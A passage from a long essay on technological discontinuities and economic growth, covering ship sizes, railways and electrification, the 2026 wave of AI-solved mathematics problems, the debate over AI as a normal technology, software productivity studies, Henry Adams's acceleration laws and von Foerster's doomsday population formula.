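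The hyperbola described the past better than the exponential did, but its predictions soon failed. No ship longer than the *Great Eastern* appeared until 1899, and none with a larger gross tonnage until 1901. The ship was also a commercial disaster. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go. Its owners put it on the Atlantic route instead, and its first American trip took in $120,000 rather than the $700,000 they had expected. When it hit a rock, no dry dock was big enough to repair it.

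The trend in ship size pointed to infinity within a few years. It led to one unprofitable ship, and nobody built a larger one for forty years. Grace wonders whether the pressures that had driven ship size upwards pushed builders towards the asymptote until they hit a new limit, though we cannot tell from one ship.

### What did not jump

Some of the most famous inventions barely changed the trends in the study. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which had begun to fall quickly before most patients could have received it. It was far less unpleasant to take than the previous drug, but not clearly much more effective. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 may have caused a moderate jump in how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, but American cotton production had been growing just as fast before it.

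The researchers measured telecommunications performance by multiplying the amount of information a link could carry per second by the distance it covered, and found no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015. On the trend for short messages across the Atlantic, however, the 1858 cable was a jump of 2,085 years. Both results can be true because the cable greatly reduced the delay for a short message but transmitted so slowly that it added very little capacity.

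Nuclear weapons also look less abrupt when measured by cost. They were a huge jump in explosive power per unit weight, but as far as Grace could tell from very uncertain estimates, they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

The study included two trends in AI, and neither jumped ten years ahead. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-labelling contest in 2012 and helped start the deep-learning boom, was only a few years ahead of previous entries. The contest was young, so there was little trend to compare it with. Chess programs improved so steadily that a point in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stands out on the chart.

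The important change in the land-speed record was in its growth rate, which counting jumps can miss. The growth rate changed suddenly and by a large amount several times, but these changes came so close together that no single record was far ahead of the long-run average. Several moderate jumps appear if we instead compare each record with the few just before it.

Sharp changes in a trend's growth rate often seem to coincide with sudden jumps. Of 38 trends, Grace counted 15 whose growth rate changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace made the count quickly and thought someone should check it, but if the count holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress soon. The steamship *Great Eastern* and the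 pyramids are exceptions. The pyramids grew from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics has recently had a sudden jump. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to December 2026, in a wave of AI results. The previous record was four in a full year, and fewer than 32 were resolved in total from 1992 to 2025.

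By AI Impacts' method, this is a jump of at least 33 years, because mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 of these problems in the previous 34 years. The jump would exceed a century only if they had resolved ten or fewer. The change in rate is more striking, since 32 problems in six months is 16 times the pace of the best earlier year. That pace cannot last on this list, because the other 68 problems would run out in about 13 months.

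Other lists give very different counts. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, and that about 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% were special cases. The results included 90 of a "top 500" that AI systems had ranked. In late November, a website that lets volunteers set their AI agents to work on open problems reported 2,616 solutions within days. But Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* notes that many of the problems came from an encyclopedia of number sequences, and that some of the agents had proved something other than the intended statement. djbinder's ranking avoids much of this problem because it is based on how much attention mathematicians had given each question.

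AI did more than disprove false conjectures, which a single counterexample can settle. Counterexamples made up just a fifth of the AI results among djbinder's top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found a similar share, 21%, in the OpenAI release.

The jump is probably partly due to a threshold, as it was with the 1919 flight. A proof with one gap that nobody can close does not count as a solution, so a system can get much better at mathematics for years without solving any famous problem. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in January 2026 AI succeeded in only 1–2% of attempts on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, mostly on easier ones. By October, OpenAI's model had results on about 9% of its 4,000 problems. The lists differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests quick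 improvement over nine months more than a change overnight.

Even the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was proved in two steps. It says that certain zeros of a function all lie on the centre line of a strip. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out zeros only in a narrowing sliver at the strip's edges. OpenAI's model then ruled them out from a quarter of the strip's width. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the full hypothesis with the company's Claude models. A week earlier, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Their forecast was nine years too late, even though the October result was already public.

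### What the jump in mathematics implies elsewhere

A jump in the number of solved problems need not bring an equal jump in the practical usefulness of mathematics. Leech and colleagues judge that the October result on the Riemann hypothesis has no practical value. It guarantees that some algorithms work without random choices, but the versions that use random choices were already fast. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) likewise knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results. But he had no doubt that some uses would come once people understood the new ideas, and he thought that critics who dwelt on the lack of immediate uses had misunderstood how mathematics progresses.

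Understanding may be the slow part of mathematical progress. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a future in which AI is better than people at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls. Litt, a mathematician, offered this as a scenario to avoid, not a prediction. *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that critics of the AI companies worry that using open problems to test models may close lines of research before they produce new techniques and questions.

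AI also raises individual mathematicians' productivity by less than it speeds up their proofs. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, dynomight (2026) estimates a personal productivity gain of about 50%, although AI often does hours of work in minutes. dynomight still has to choose theorems, understand the proofs and write them up. Similarly, a plane that flew ten times faster would not make a trip from London to Rome nearly ten times shorter, because the passenger still has to get to the airport and wait. This matches Grace's finding that single features jump more often than overall value does. But dynomight also expects the gain to grow as people reorganise their work around fast proofs instead of speeding up one step of the old routine.

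Yudkowsky draws a much larger conclusion in the comment that thezvi quotes: the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Results in physics offer some support for the first part of that claim. Understanding AI's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* describes a benchmark of 50 unpublished problems, each of which would take a leading physicist about a day. In September 2026 the best models solved about 60% of them. Soon afterwards GPT-6 Astra got 49 right and found errors in several of the physicists' answers.

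These were like mathematics because they were calculations with definite answers. In physics, AI can suggest a theory as quickly as it can write a proof, but someone may still have to build an experiment to test the theory.

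## How far and how fast the economy responded

One technology can improve sharply without raising a country's income much. The broadest common test for a break in growth is income per head, which is the value of everything a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation and divided by its population. The economist Angus Maddison made the most widely used long-run estimates by reconstructing national accounts for periods before governments kept them.

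### Income per head in Britain and the United States

Maddison's figures imply these average growth rates per year.

| Period | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1700–1820 | 0.3% | – |
| 1820–1870 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 1870–1913 | 1.0% | 1.8% |
| 1913–1950 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| 1950–1973 | 2.4% | 2.5% |

British incomes would have taken more than 250 years to double at the growth rate of 1700–1820, but about 55 years at the rate of 1820–1870. Growth clearly sped up, but the timing only loosely matches the spread of the railway and the telegraph. British growth averaged about 1.0% a year between 1820 and 1850, when most of the country still had no trains, and about 1.6% between 1850 and 1870, when railways and telegraph lines reached nearly everywhere. It then slowed, just as telephones and electric light arrived.

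American growth rose later and further, then slowed after 1913, partly because the Great Depression cut income per head by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933. The earliest American figures are rough because the 1840 census was the first to record production in much detail.

By 1950 the average American had nearly eight times the income of 1820, and the average Briton about four times, whereas the speed of news from Asia had increased 220-fold in only 72 years. The growth rate did not keep climbing as incomes rose in either the United States or Britain, so growth was not hyperbolic. The fastest growth in the table came after 1950, when cars, electrical appliances and other things invented decades earlier were still spreading in both countries.

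### Gordon's special century

The American economist Robert Gordon thinks the period was exceptional, but dates it later. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he calls 1870–1970 a "special century". In 1870, most American families carried their water in by hand, heated their homes with wood or coal and travelled by horse if there was no railway nearby. By 1940, many city homes were connected to electricity, gas, water, sewage and telephone networks.

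Gordon argues most of these changes could happen only once. A city can bring running water to homes that have none, but after that it can only improve the pipes. Platt reasoned similarly about speed. Gordon also thinks income figures miss a large part of the gain. They reflect what a family paid for electric light, but not the benefit of no longer breathing smoke from oil lamps.

His evidence for a peak comes from output per hour of work. In the United States it grew by about 1.8% a year from 1870 to 1920, 2.8% from 1920 to 1970, and 1.6% from 1970 to 2014. Some of this growth came from more machinery and better schooling. Economists attribute the rest to total factor productivity, a rough measure of technical and organisational progress, which grew only about a third as fast after 1970 as in the previous fifty years.

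These figures support the idea of a great transformation, but with dates closer to Bisson's than to Shalizi's. They also show a long delay between invention and faster growth. Inventors had produced the telephone, the light bulb and the petrol car by 1886, yet output per hour grew fastest after 1920.

Gordon's claim that the century cannot be repeated is weaker. He is right that running water can be introduced only once, but that was also true of every earlier invention, and people still found new ones.

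### What the railways were worth

Growth rates cannot show how much any one technology contributed, because many things changed at once. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel tried to isolate the effect of the American railways by asking what the country would have lost without them. He measured the *social saving*, the extra cost of moving the same goods between the same places by the next best means.

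Suppose merchants send a million tons of wheat east each year by rail at $5 a ton. Shipping by canal costs only $4 a ton, but carrying the wheat to and from the water by wagon adds $1. Canals also freeze in winter, so merchants must keep larger stocks in the east, which adds another $2. The full cost by water is $7 a ton, $2 more than by rail. The railway's social saving is therefore $2 million a year, or 2% of national income if that income is $100 million.

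Fogel regarded this as an upper limit, because people would ship less at the higher price. If merchants shipped only 800,000 tons at $7, they would pay an extra $1.6 million. The other 200,000 tons must have been worth shipping at $5 but not at $7, so the loss from not shipping them is between $0 and $2 a ton. At an average of $1, that adds $200,000, for a total loss of $1.8 million instead of $2 million.

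Fogel estimated that the social saving from railways on farm goods in 1890 was about 2.7% of national income, or 1.8% if Americans without railways had dug more canals and improved their roads. The economy was growing by about 4% a year, so losing 2.7% would have set it back about eight months. *Tracks to Modernity* (2025), a study of railways in Denmark, recounts Fogel's argument that waterways could have replaced the railway. Many historians had considered the railway indispensable to American growth.

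Comparing places with and without railways does not by itself show how much railways added to a country's economy. *Tracks to Modernity* also cites research showing that Swedish towns that got trains early kept growing faster than others. But some of that growth may have come from people and businesses moving from towns without a station, which would not be a gain for Sweden as a whole.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, dealt with this problem by measuring each county's "market access". A county's access is the sum of the populations of all other counties, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the cost of trading with it rises. The weight is τ⁻ᶿ, where τ is the cost of a good on arrival divided by its cost at the start, and θ measures how strongly trade responds to cost. If θ is 8 and a new line cuts τ from 1.3 to 1.1, the weight rises from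 0.12 to 0.47, as if the distant county had almost four times as many people. A new line changes access even in counties it never enters, so the measure includes counties that lose from the line as well as those that gain.

Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck estimated that without railways, American farmland would have been worth 60% less in 1890. The yearly loss would have been only about 3.2% of national income, slightly above Robert Fogel's estimate. They disagreed with Fogel more about canals, estimating that new ones would have made up for only a small part of the loss.

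### Why a later estimate is nine times as large

Richard Hornbeck then studied manufacturing with the economist Martin Rotemberg, and the estimate rose sharply. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, they found that American output would have been about 25% lower in 1890 without the expanded rail network, a loss of $3 billion. Chicago Booth's *Where Does New Technology Have the Biggest Impact?* gives 28% for the same year, and Hornbeck (2025), in *Amplified Gains from Transportation*, gives 27%, or 24% if the country had built the canals Fogel proposed. The figure varies between versions of the work, but it is always around nine or ten times Fogel's.

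The difference comes mainly from an assumption about the goods that people stop sending. In the wheat example, the 200,000 missing tons cost the country little because merchants were almost indifferent to sending them. This reasoning holds if businesses everywhere expand until the last thing they make is worth only what it costs to make. Hornbeck and Rotemberg, in *Railroads, Reallocation, and the Rise of American Manufacturing*, argue that American manufacturers were well short of that point, so their extra output would have been worth much more than the materials and labour it required.

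If mills would have turned each missing ton into flour worth $20 more than the wheat, labour and other inputs combined, losing 200,000 tons would cost another $4 million. That is twice the whole social saving, so Fogel's figure would no longer be an upper limit.

A research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute explains this with a story Hornbeck tells his students. Amy produces more per unit of input than Sally, but she works so briefly that she adds only 10 units in an afternoon, while Sally adds 60. A small, efficient workshop in a remote town may be like Amy. The railway can help the country by letting the workshop sell more, even if the workshop becomes no more efficient.

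Hornbeck and Rotemberg's result therefore depends on the size of the gap between value and cost, which they infer from records of what manufacturers bought and sold. If those records left out some costs, such as the risk that owners took, the gap and the gain were both smaller than they estimate. Much of the gain also came through population, since more people moved to a country with railways. Without railways, national output could have been 25% lower, but income per head would have fallen by much less.

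Even the largest estimate does not imply that railways caused runaway growth. Spread over fifty years, a loss of 28% by 1890 means railways added about 0.7 percentage points a year to total growth of about 4%. Fogel's figure implies 0.05 points. The larger estimate is more persuasive for a country with so many isolated producers, and it makes railways one of the main causes of American growth, though most of that growth came from other sources.

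Fogel's critics also found that the railway companies kept little of the value they created. The Becker Friedman Institute reports that capital invested in the railways returned 43% a year to society. The companies received only 8% of that return, a profit of about 3.4% a year.

### Why factories waited for the electric motor

The first power stations opened in London and New York in the early 1880s. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3% of homes had electric light. Both shares reached half roughly two decades later.

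A steam-powered factory usually had one large engine that turned long shafts under the ceilings, and belts ran from the shafts to the machines. Because power was lost along the way, owners packed machines close to the shafts and stacked the factory's floors around the engine. History News Network points out that the belts all moved at the same speed. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

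At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept everything else the same. Newport notes in *On the Dynamo and Email* that putting a small motor on each machine now seems the obvious way to use electricity, but factories took decades to adopt it. With separate motors, a factory no longer needed shafts or belts. It could occupy a single floor, with a lighter roof that let in daylight and left room for a crane. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and switch off the ones they weren't using.

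Most of those gains required a new building, and David argues that replacing one that still worked was unprofitable. Suppose an old steam mill makes cloth at a running cost of $10 a roll. A new electric mill would cost $8 a roll to run, plus $3 a roll for the building, or $11 in total. Someone without a mill would choose electricity, because a new steam mill would cost $10 a roll plus the building. But someone who already owned the steam mill would keep it, because running it costs only $10 a roll. New motors therefore spread first in industries that were building new factories anyway.

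In the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew about five percentage points a year faster than in the decade before. David found that the spread of electric motors could account statistically for about half of that increase. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, trace the surge to the new kind of factory, and also to the First World War and new immigration laws, which had cut the supply of cheap labour and given managers a stronger reason to reorganise.

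New technologies can also take time to affect national figures because they start small. If an industry makes up 2% of an economy and its productivity grows by 10% a year, it adds 0.2 percentage points to national growth. The IMF (2025) attributes early steam power's small effect on total productivity to this and to the need to reorganise. Computers were also slow to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity did not surge until the late 1990s, as DeLong recounts.

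### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, makes the strongest use of this history in the debate about AI. In it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy. They count even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word is not meant to belittle AI. They expect AI's effects to depend on four stages, each with its own speed limit. *Invention* produces new methods, such as large language models. *Innovation* turns them into products. *Adoption* is the decision to use a product, and *diffusion* is the wider change in organisations, laws and habits that makes the product useful. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan gave the electrification of factories as the precedent for diffusion.

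Fast progress at the first stage is therefore not evidence against the view that AI is a normal technology. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published later in 2025, says explicitly that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about this view. Rapid change in how hospitals, courts and factories work would refute it, but the sudden run of mathematical proofs in 2026 does not.

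The same guide distinguishes deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may hardly use it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also relied on an August 2024 survey, which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The survey researchers estimated that this use raised productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, which implies that they assumed an hour with AI produced about a quarter more than an hour without it. The overall gain was small because people used AI for so few of their working hours.

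Their emphasis has since shifted. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They give the example of medicine, where AI may find promising drugs faster but clinical trials take years. If a drug needs three years of laboratory work and seven of trials, making the laboratory work instantaneous cuts the total only from ten years to seven.

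They start work at this obstacle, where they write that many people would stop. They ask whether computer simulation could replace some tests and how regulators could change their procedures. This is like asking how the owners of David's factories could have rebuilt them sooner. Their advice makes their forecast harder to test, because if it succeeds, AI will spread faster than they predicted.

### Networks that already exist

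AI has an advantage over the electric motor because its users already have the infrastructure it needs. More than a billion people now use AI, four years after the launch of ChatGPT, whereas only 3% of American homes had electric light twenty years after Edison's light bulb. Anthropic (2025) attributes AI's fast spread partly to existing digital infrastructure and partly to people being able to use it by typing or speaking, without special training. It reports that the share of American employees who used AI at work rose from 20% to 40% in two years. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* likewise concludes that people are adopting AI faster than they adopted most technologies in history.

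The comparison makes AI look a little faster than it should. Some of the delay happened before AI arrived, while telephone companies, internet providers and computer makers spent decades building the networks and computers it runs on. That does not support scepticism about the next few years, though, because this infrastructure already exists.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI has an advantage in deployment but think it is small. They write that people who bought a computer in the 1990s had years to get used to the idea, while each new AI feature arrives at once and people have to make a decision about it. This makes adoption feel dramatically faster, but they estimate that it is only slightly faster, since deployment was just one of many slow steps.

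The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, whose writers include the team behind the AI 2027 forecast, takes the opposite view. It argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, such as courts and hospital managers, when the most aggressive users will set the pace. A hospital might spend years approving a tool that predicts sepsis, but a doctor can ask a chatbot about a patient right away. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier. The surveys evidently covered different groups or used different questions, so neither number is strong evidence.

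Their better point is that an average can miss the users who matter most, which in their scenario are AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI speeds up research inside AI companies, much stronger systems could arrive while most of the economy is still working in the old way.

Another reply is that AI might adapt itself to the job, a possibility raised in *Lab vs. Life*, an essay largely sympathetic to both sides. With earlier technologies, people had to restructure the job around the technology, for example by redesigning factories to make the best use of electric motors. An AI system can already read a company's manuals, write software that connects it to old databases and draft new procedures for the staff.

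This seems the most important difference from electrification, and it weakens the analogy with the steam mill. A firm that runs mostly on software has no building to wear out, and a new competitor can organise itself around AI in weeks. But better drafting does not remove some obstacles. Narayanan and Kapoor mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though everyone can see the harm in not modernising it. AI could write the plan for a new system, but officials, airlines and unions would still have to agree to it, and somebody would have to pay for it.

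### The test case of software

AI should spread fastest in programming, because the work is digital, few laws restrict it, and programmers like new tools. Several large studies have compared how much code people write with AI to how much finished software they produce.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases of new software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match either. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* gives separate figures, apparently from an earlier stage of the same research, for agents that write code alongside a programmer. Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software* (2026) reports that Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 companies, with over 700,000 employees, between 2021 and March 2026 to see what happened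 after a company introduced agents that write and submit code on their own.

| What AI increased | IT Brew | Chen and Stratton |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 741% | 30% |
| Proposed changes to a program | 65% | 23% |
| Finished products | 20% (releases) | No significant change (completed features) |

The studies disagree widely about the size of the effect, but in both the gain shrinks with each step towards the user.

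Chen and Stratton found that work was held up in review. The average time between proposing a change and adding it to the program rose by 49%. The share of changes that reviewers sent back for correction almost doubled, and companies moved more of their staff into reviewing. This resembles the factory that put an electric motor in the old engine room, because one part of the process became much faster while the rest stayed as it was.

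Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, describes the limit. If a task takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes 1/(1 − p + p/s) times faster. A 180% increase means s is 2.8, and a 30% increase in output means the whole job is 1.3 times faster, which together imply that writing code was about 36% of the work. Even if AI wrote code instantly, output would rise by only 56% unless the other 64% of the work also changed.

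The main dispute is whether the pace of the economy's response can change. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, an essay from the newsletter that Narayanan and Kapoor founded, divides software work into deciding, executing and delivering. AI speeds up execution, but the essay argues that better AI alone will not remove the limits on deciding and delivering.

That is plausible for deciding what to build, because somebody has to want the product, but it looks too strong for reviewing. Chen and Stratton expect much of the bottleneck to shrink if AI writes better code that needs less checking, and AI can do some of the checking too. By March 2026, 80% of the companies used an AI reviewer of some kind, though AI took part in reviewing only about 11% of proposed changes. So the companies had barely begun to adapt the process to AI, even though their industry was well placed to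 do so. The study also ended before the strongest current models appeared. By then 95% of the companies had adopted agents, but many had done it so recently that they were still working out how to use them.

Forecasts can also badly overestimate how quickly AI will replace workers, as radiology shows. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would surpass them within five years. Narayanan notes that projections still show the profession growing for decades. He suspects that a job may be more than a bundle of tasks, so automating many of its tasks does not eliminate the job.

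### Output per hour since 2019

Output per hour in the United States is rising faster than it did in the 2010s, but not unusually fast by historical standards. If AI were already transforming the economy, growth should be unusually fast. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), citing the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year before. (The 3.6% in the headline is growth in that quarter alone, expressed as an annual rate.) Growth has averaged 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019.

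AI cannot explain all of that improvement, because the period begins three years before ChatGPT was released. Productivity growth also hasn't sped up as AI has improved. According to the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), the Bureau now puts growth at 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, the slowest of the three years.

Productivity growth so far has also been faster than Gordon forecast, whether or not AI is the reason. In 2016 he predicted that American output per hour would grow by about 1.2% a year until 2040. His forecast covers the whole economy, where productivity usually grows a little more slowly than in the business sector, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

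Some economists expect AI's contribution to productivity growth to stay small. *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), from the Penn Wharton Budget Model, projects that it will peak at 0.2 percentage points a year in 2032 and leave the economy 1.5% larger by 2035 than it would otherwise be. After that, once everyone who can use AI is using it, growth would fall back almost to its old rate. The forecast is based on the work that AI could affect, which makes up about 40% of the economy.

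This forecast resembles Fogel's method, since it takes existing work and estimates how much cheaper it becomes. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's railway estimate suggests that such calculations can miss most of the effect when a technology lets businesses grow that could not grow before. AI may or may not do that on the same scale. The forecast also dates from September 2025, so it could not take into account improvements in AI over the following year.

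Four years of national statistics are a short record for judging how the economy has responded to AI. The break in British growth after 1820 raised the annual rate by only about one percentage point. American productivity growth fell by slightly more than that between 2024 and the latest figures. With short-term swings this large, a break the size of Britain's could be under way in the United States now, and economists might need a decade to be sure of it.

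## Growth curves fitted to history, from Henry Adams to today

A few years of statistics cannot show whether growth has changed course, so some writers fit a curve to centuries or millennia of data and extend it into the future. The American historian Henry Adams did this early, while living through what Shalizi considers the singularity. Adams was born in 1838, when the *Great Western* first steamed to New York, and died in 1918, the year Shalizi thinks the singularity ended.

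### Adams and the doubling of coal power

In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), a chapter of his autobiography, Adams used coal to measure progress. He estimated that the power people got from the world's coal doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. Fisher and Severini describe this as the doubling of coal extraction, but Adams counted useful power, and a ton of coal yielded three or four times as much of it in 1900 as in 1840. Six doublings multiply power by 64, so the tonnage need only have grown 16- to 21-fold, doubling about every 14 or 15 years.

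Adams tried to test his rate on ships. An ocean steamer of 1905 had engines of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that for every ten years back to 1835 gives 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough. But he named no ship of 1835 to compare this with, so the figure comes only from his own rule.

Despite the chapter's title, doubling every ten years is exponential growth at a constant rate of about 7% a year, and no date on the curve stands out. Adams found a rising growth rate only by going further back, where he had no figures. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of 25 or 50 years and said that the exact number hardly mattered. He then proposed a different rule, in which the force acting on people in each century is the square of the force in the century before, and admitted that any other formula would do as well.

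Adams thought that Americans alive in 2000 would all be able to command limitless power, provided progress kept up the pace of the previous century. If coal power had kept doubling every decade for another twelve decades, it would have grown about 4,000-fold. The world's coal output has grown only about tenfold since 1900, though more efficient power stations now get a few times as much power from each ton. Adams had allowed for this outcome, remarking that if the human mind grew like a vegetable, it would have to reach a limit.

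### The square-root rule of 1909

Adams did produce dates in his next attempt, *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909). He borrowed the idea of a phase from physics, where ice, water and steam are phases of one substance. He proposed that human thought also passes through phases, and that each lasts the square root of the number of years in the one before. He thought he could date the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo, Newton and the steam engine, to 1600–1900. An Electric Phase would follow, and then an "Ethereal" one, which would bring thought to the limit of its possibilities.

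Adams was unsure when the Mechanical Phase had ended or would end. He mentioned three possible dates and worked out the consequences of the later two.

| Phase | If the Mechanical Phase ends in 1870 | If it ends in 1900 | If it ends in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | 270 years | 300 years | 400 years |
| Electric | 16.4 years, to 1886 | 17.3 years, to 1917 | 20 years, to 2020 |
| Ethereal | 4.1 years, to 1890 | 4.2 years, to 1921 | 4.5 years, to about 2025 |

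This is how Adams reached both 1921 and 2025. He considered the difference negligible, and it is for the length of the last phase. But the final date is the chosen end of the Mechanical Phase plus 20 to 25 years, so it moves with that choice. The year 2025 looks uncanny now only because Adams happened to allow a round hundred years for error. If the Mechanical Phase ended in 1870, the limit had passed nineteen years before he wrote.

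A worse flaw is that the rule gives different dates depending on the unit of time, which no real law of history could do. Three hundred years is 30 decades, and the square root of 30 is about 5.5. Measured in decades, the Electric Phase therefore lasts 55 years instead of 17, and the Ethereal Phase ends in 1978. Measured in months, the Electric Phase is over by 1905.

The rule works no better when applied backward in time. Adams squared 300 to get 90,000 years for the Religious Phase before 1600, and thought a physicist might quibble with the result. If he had squared that figure too, the earlier phase of animal instinct would have lasted 8.1 billion years, nearly twice the age of the Earth.

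The phases also don't converge on a final date, because repeated square roots of a number above 1 get ever closer to 1. After 1921 the phases would go on for ever, each a little over a year long, but Adams chose to stop the series. He left open whether a long stationary period might follow, such as the economist John Stuart Mill had foreseen, or whether people might go on to control the forces of nature "on a cosmic scale".

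### A population formula with a date

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) had a data series and a mechanism, both of which Adams lacked. Heinz von Foerster was a physicist at the University of Illinois, and the other two were his students. They began with fruit flies in a milk bottle, which multiply more slowly as the bottle fills up because they compete for food. People can talk and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming its environment and therefore grow faster.

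They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The result, where N is the number of people and t is the date in years, was:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

As t approaches 2026.87, the denominator approaches zero and the population becomes infinite. The growth rate at any date is 0.99 divided by the years remaining, or about 1.5% in 1960. The yearly increase is proportional to N^2.01, which is almost the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, where the exponent is 2. Each doubling takes about half the time that is left. On this formula, the population would have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025 (Shendruk, *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, 2026).

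The date 2026.87 corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026, which was also von Foerster's birthday. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, and the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that the exact day was a joke (*Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, 2026).

The rest of the paper was more serious. Its writers noted that population had stayed within about 7% of the curve through several technological revolutions, so people had always found ways to feed themselves. They expected this to continue for at least three more generations. Hence their most famous line, that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but "be squeezed to death". They wanted people to halve the birth rate before that happened.

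They also claimed that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But none of those rulers had reliable population estimates, or any reason to choose this equation over an exponential one. The formula also fails for the distant past. By the paper's own calculation, it puts the first human 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

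Mathematicians and demographers wrote to *Science* calling the work "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026). Textbooks on ecology and demography nevertheless cited it for decades, usually at face value, and its predictions were very accurate for a long time.

| Date | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth rate by the formula |
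|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1993 | 5.5 billion | 5.6 billion | 2.9% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| Mid-2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion | 270% |

### How falling fertility broke the feedback

The date has now passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts growth for the year at 0.83%. The rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The United Nations (2024) expected the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

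Growth began to slow three years after the paper appeared, but the formula's population figures stayed close to the truth for another thirty years. Actual growth in 1963 was well above the 1.6% that the formula gave for that year, so population ran ahead of the curve and took decades of slower growth to fall behind it. The formula still matched the actual population in 1985, although the feedback it described had already failed. Hyperbolic growth requires the growth rate to keep rising, so a fall in the rate reveals such a failure much earlier than the population total does.

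The feedback had two parts. More people produced better technology, and better technology let more people survive and raise children. Nothing in the record since 1960 shows that the first part has stopped, but the second has, because people who became richer chose to have fewer children. Von Foerster and his students thought society would need a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism like a thermostat, to bring families down to just over two children. The world's birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, which is almost exactly the cut they asked for. Some governments, above all China's, used coercion to speed the decline, but in most countries couples made the decision for themselves.

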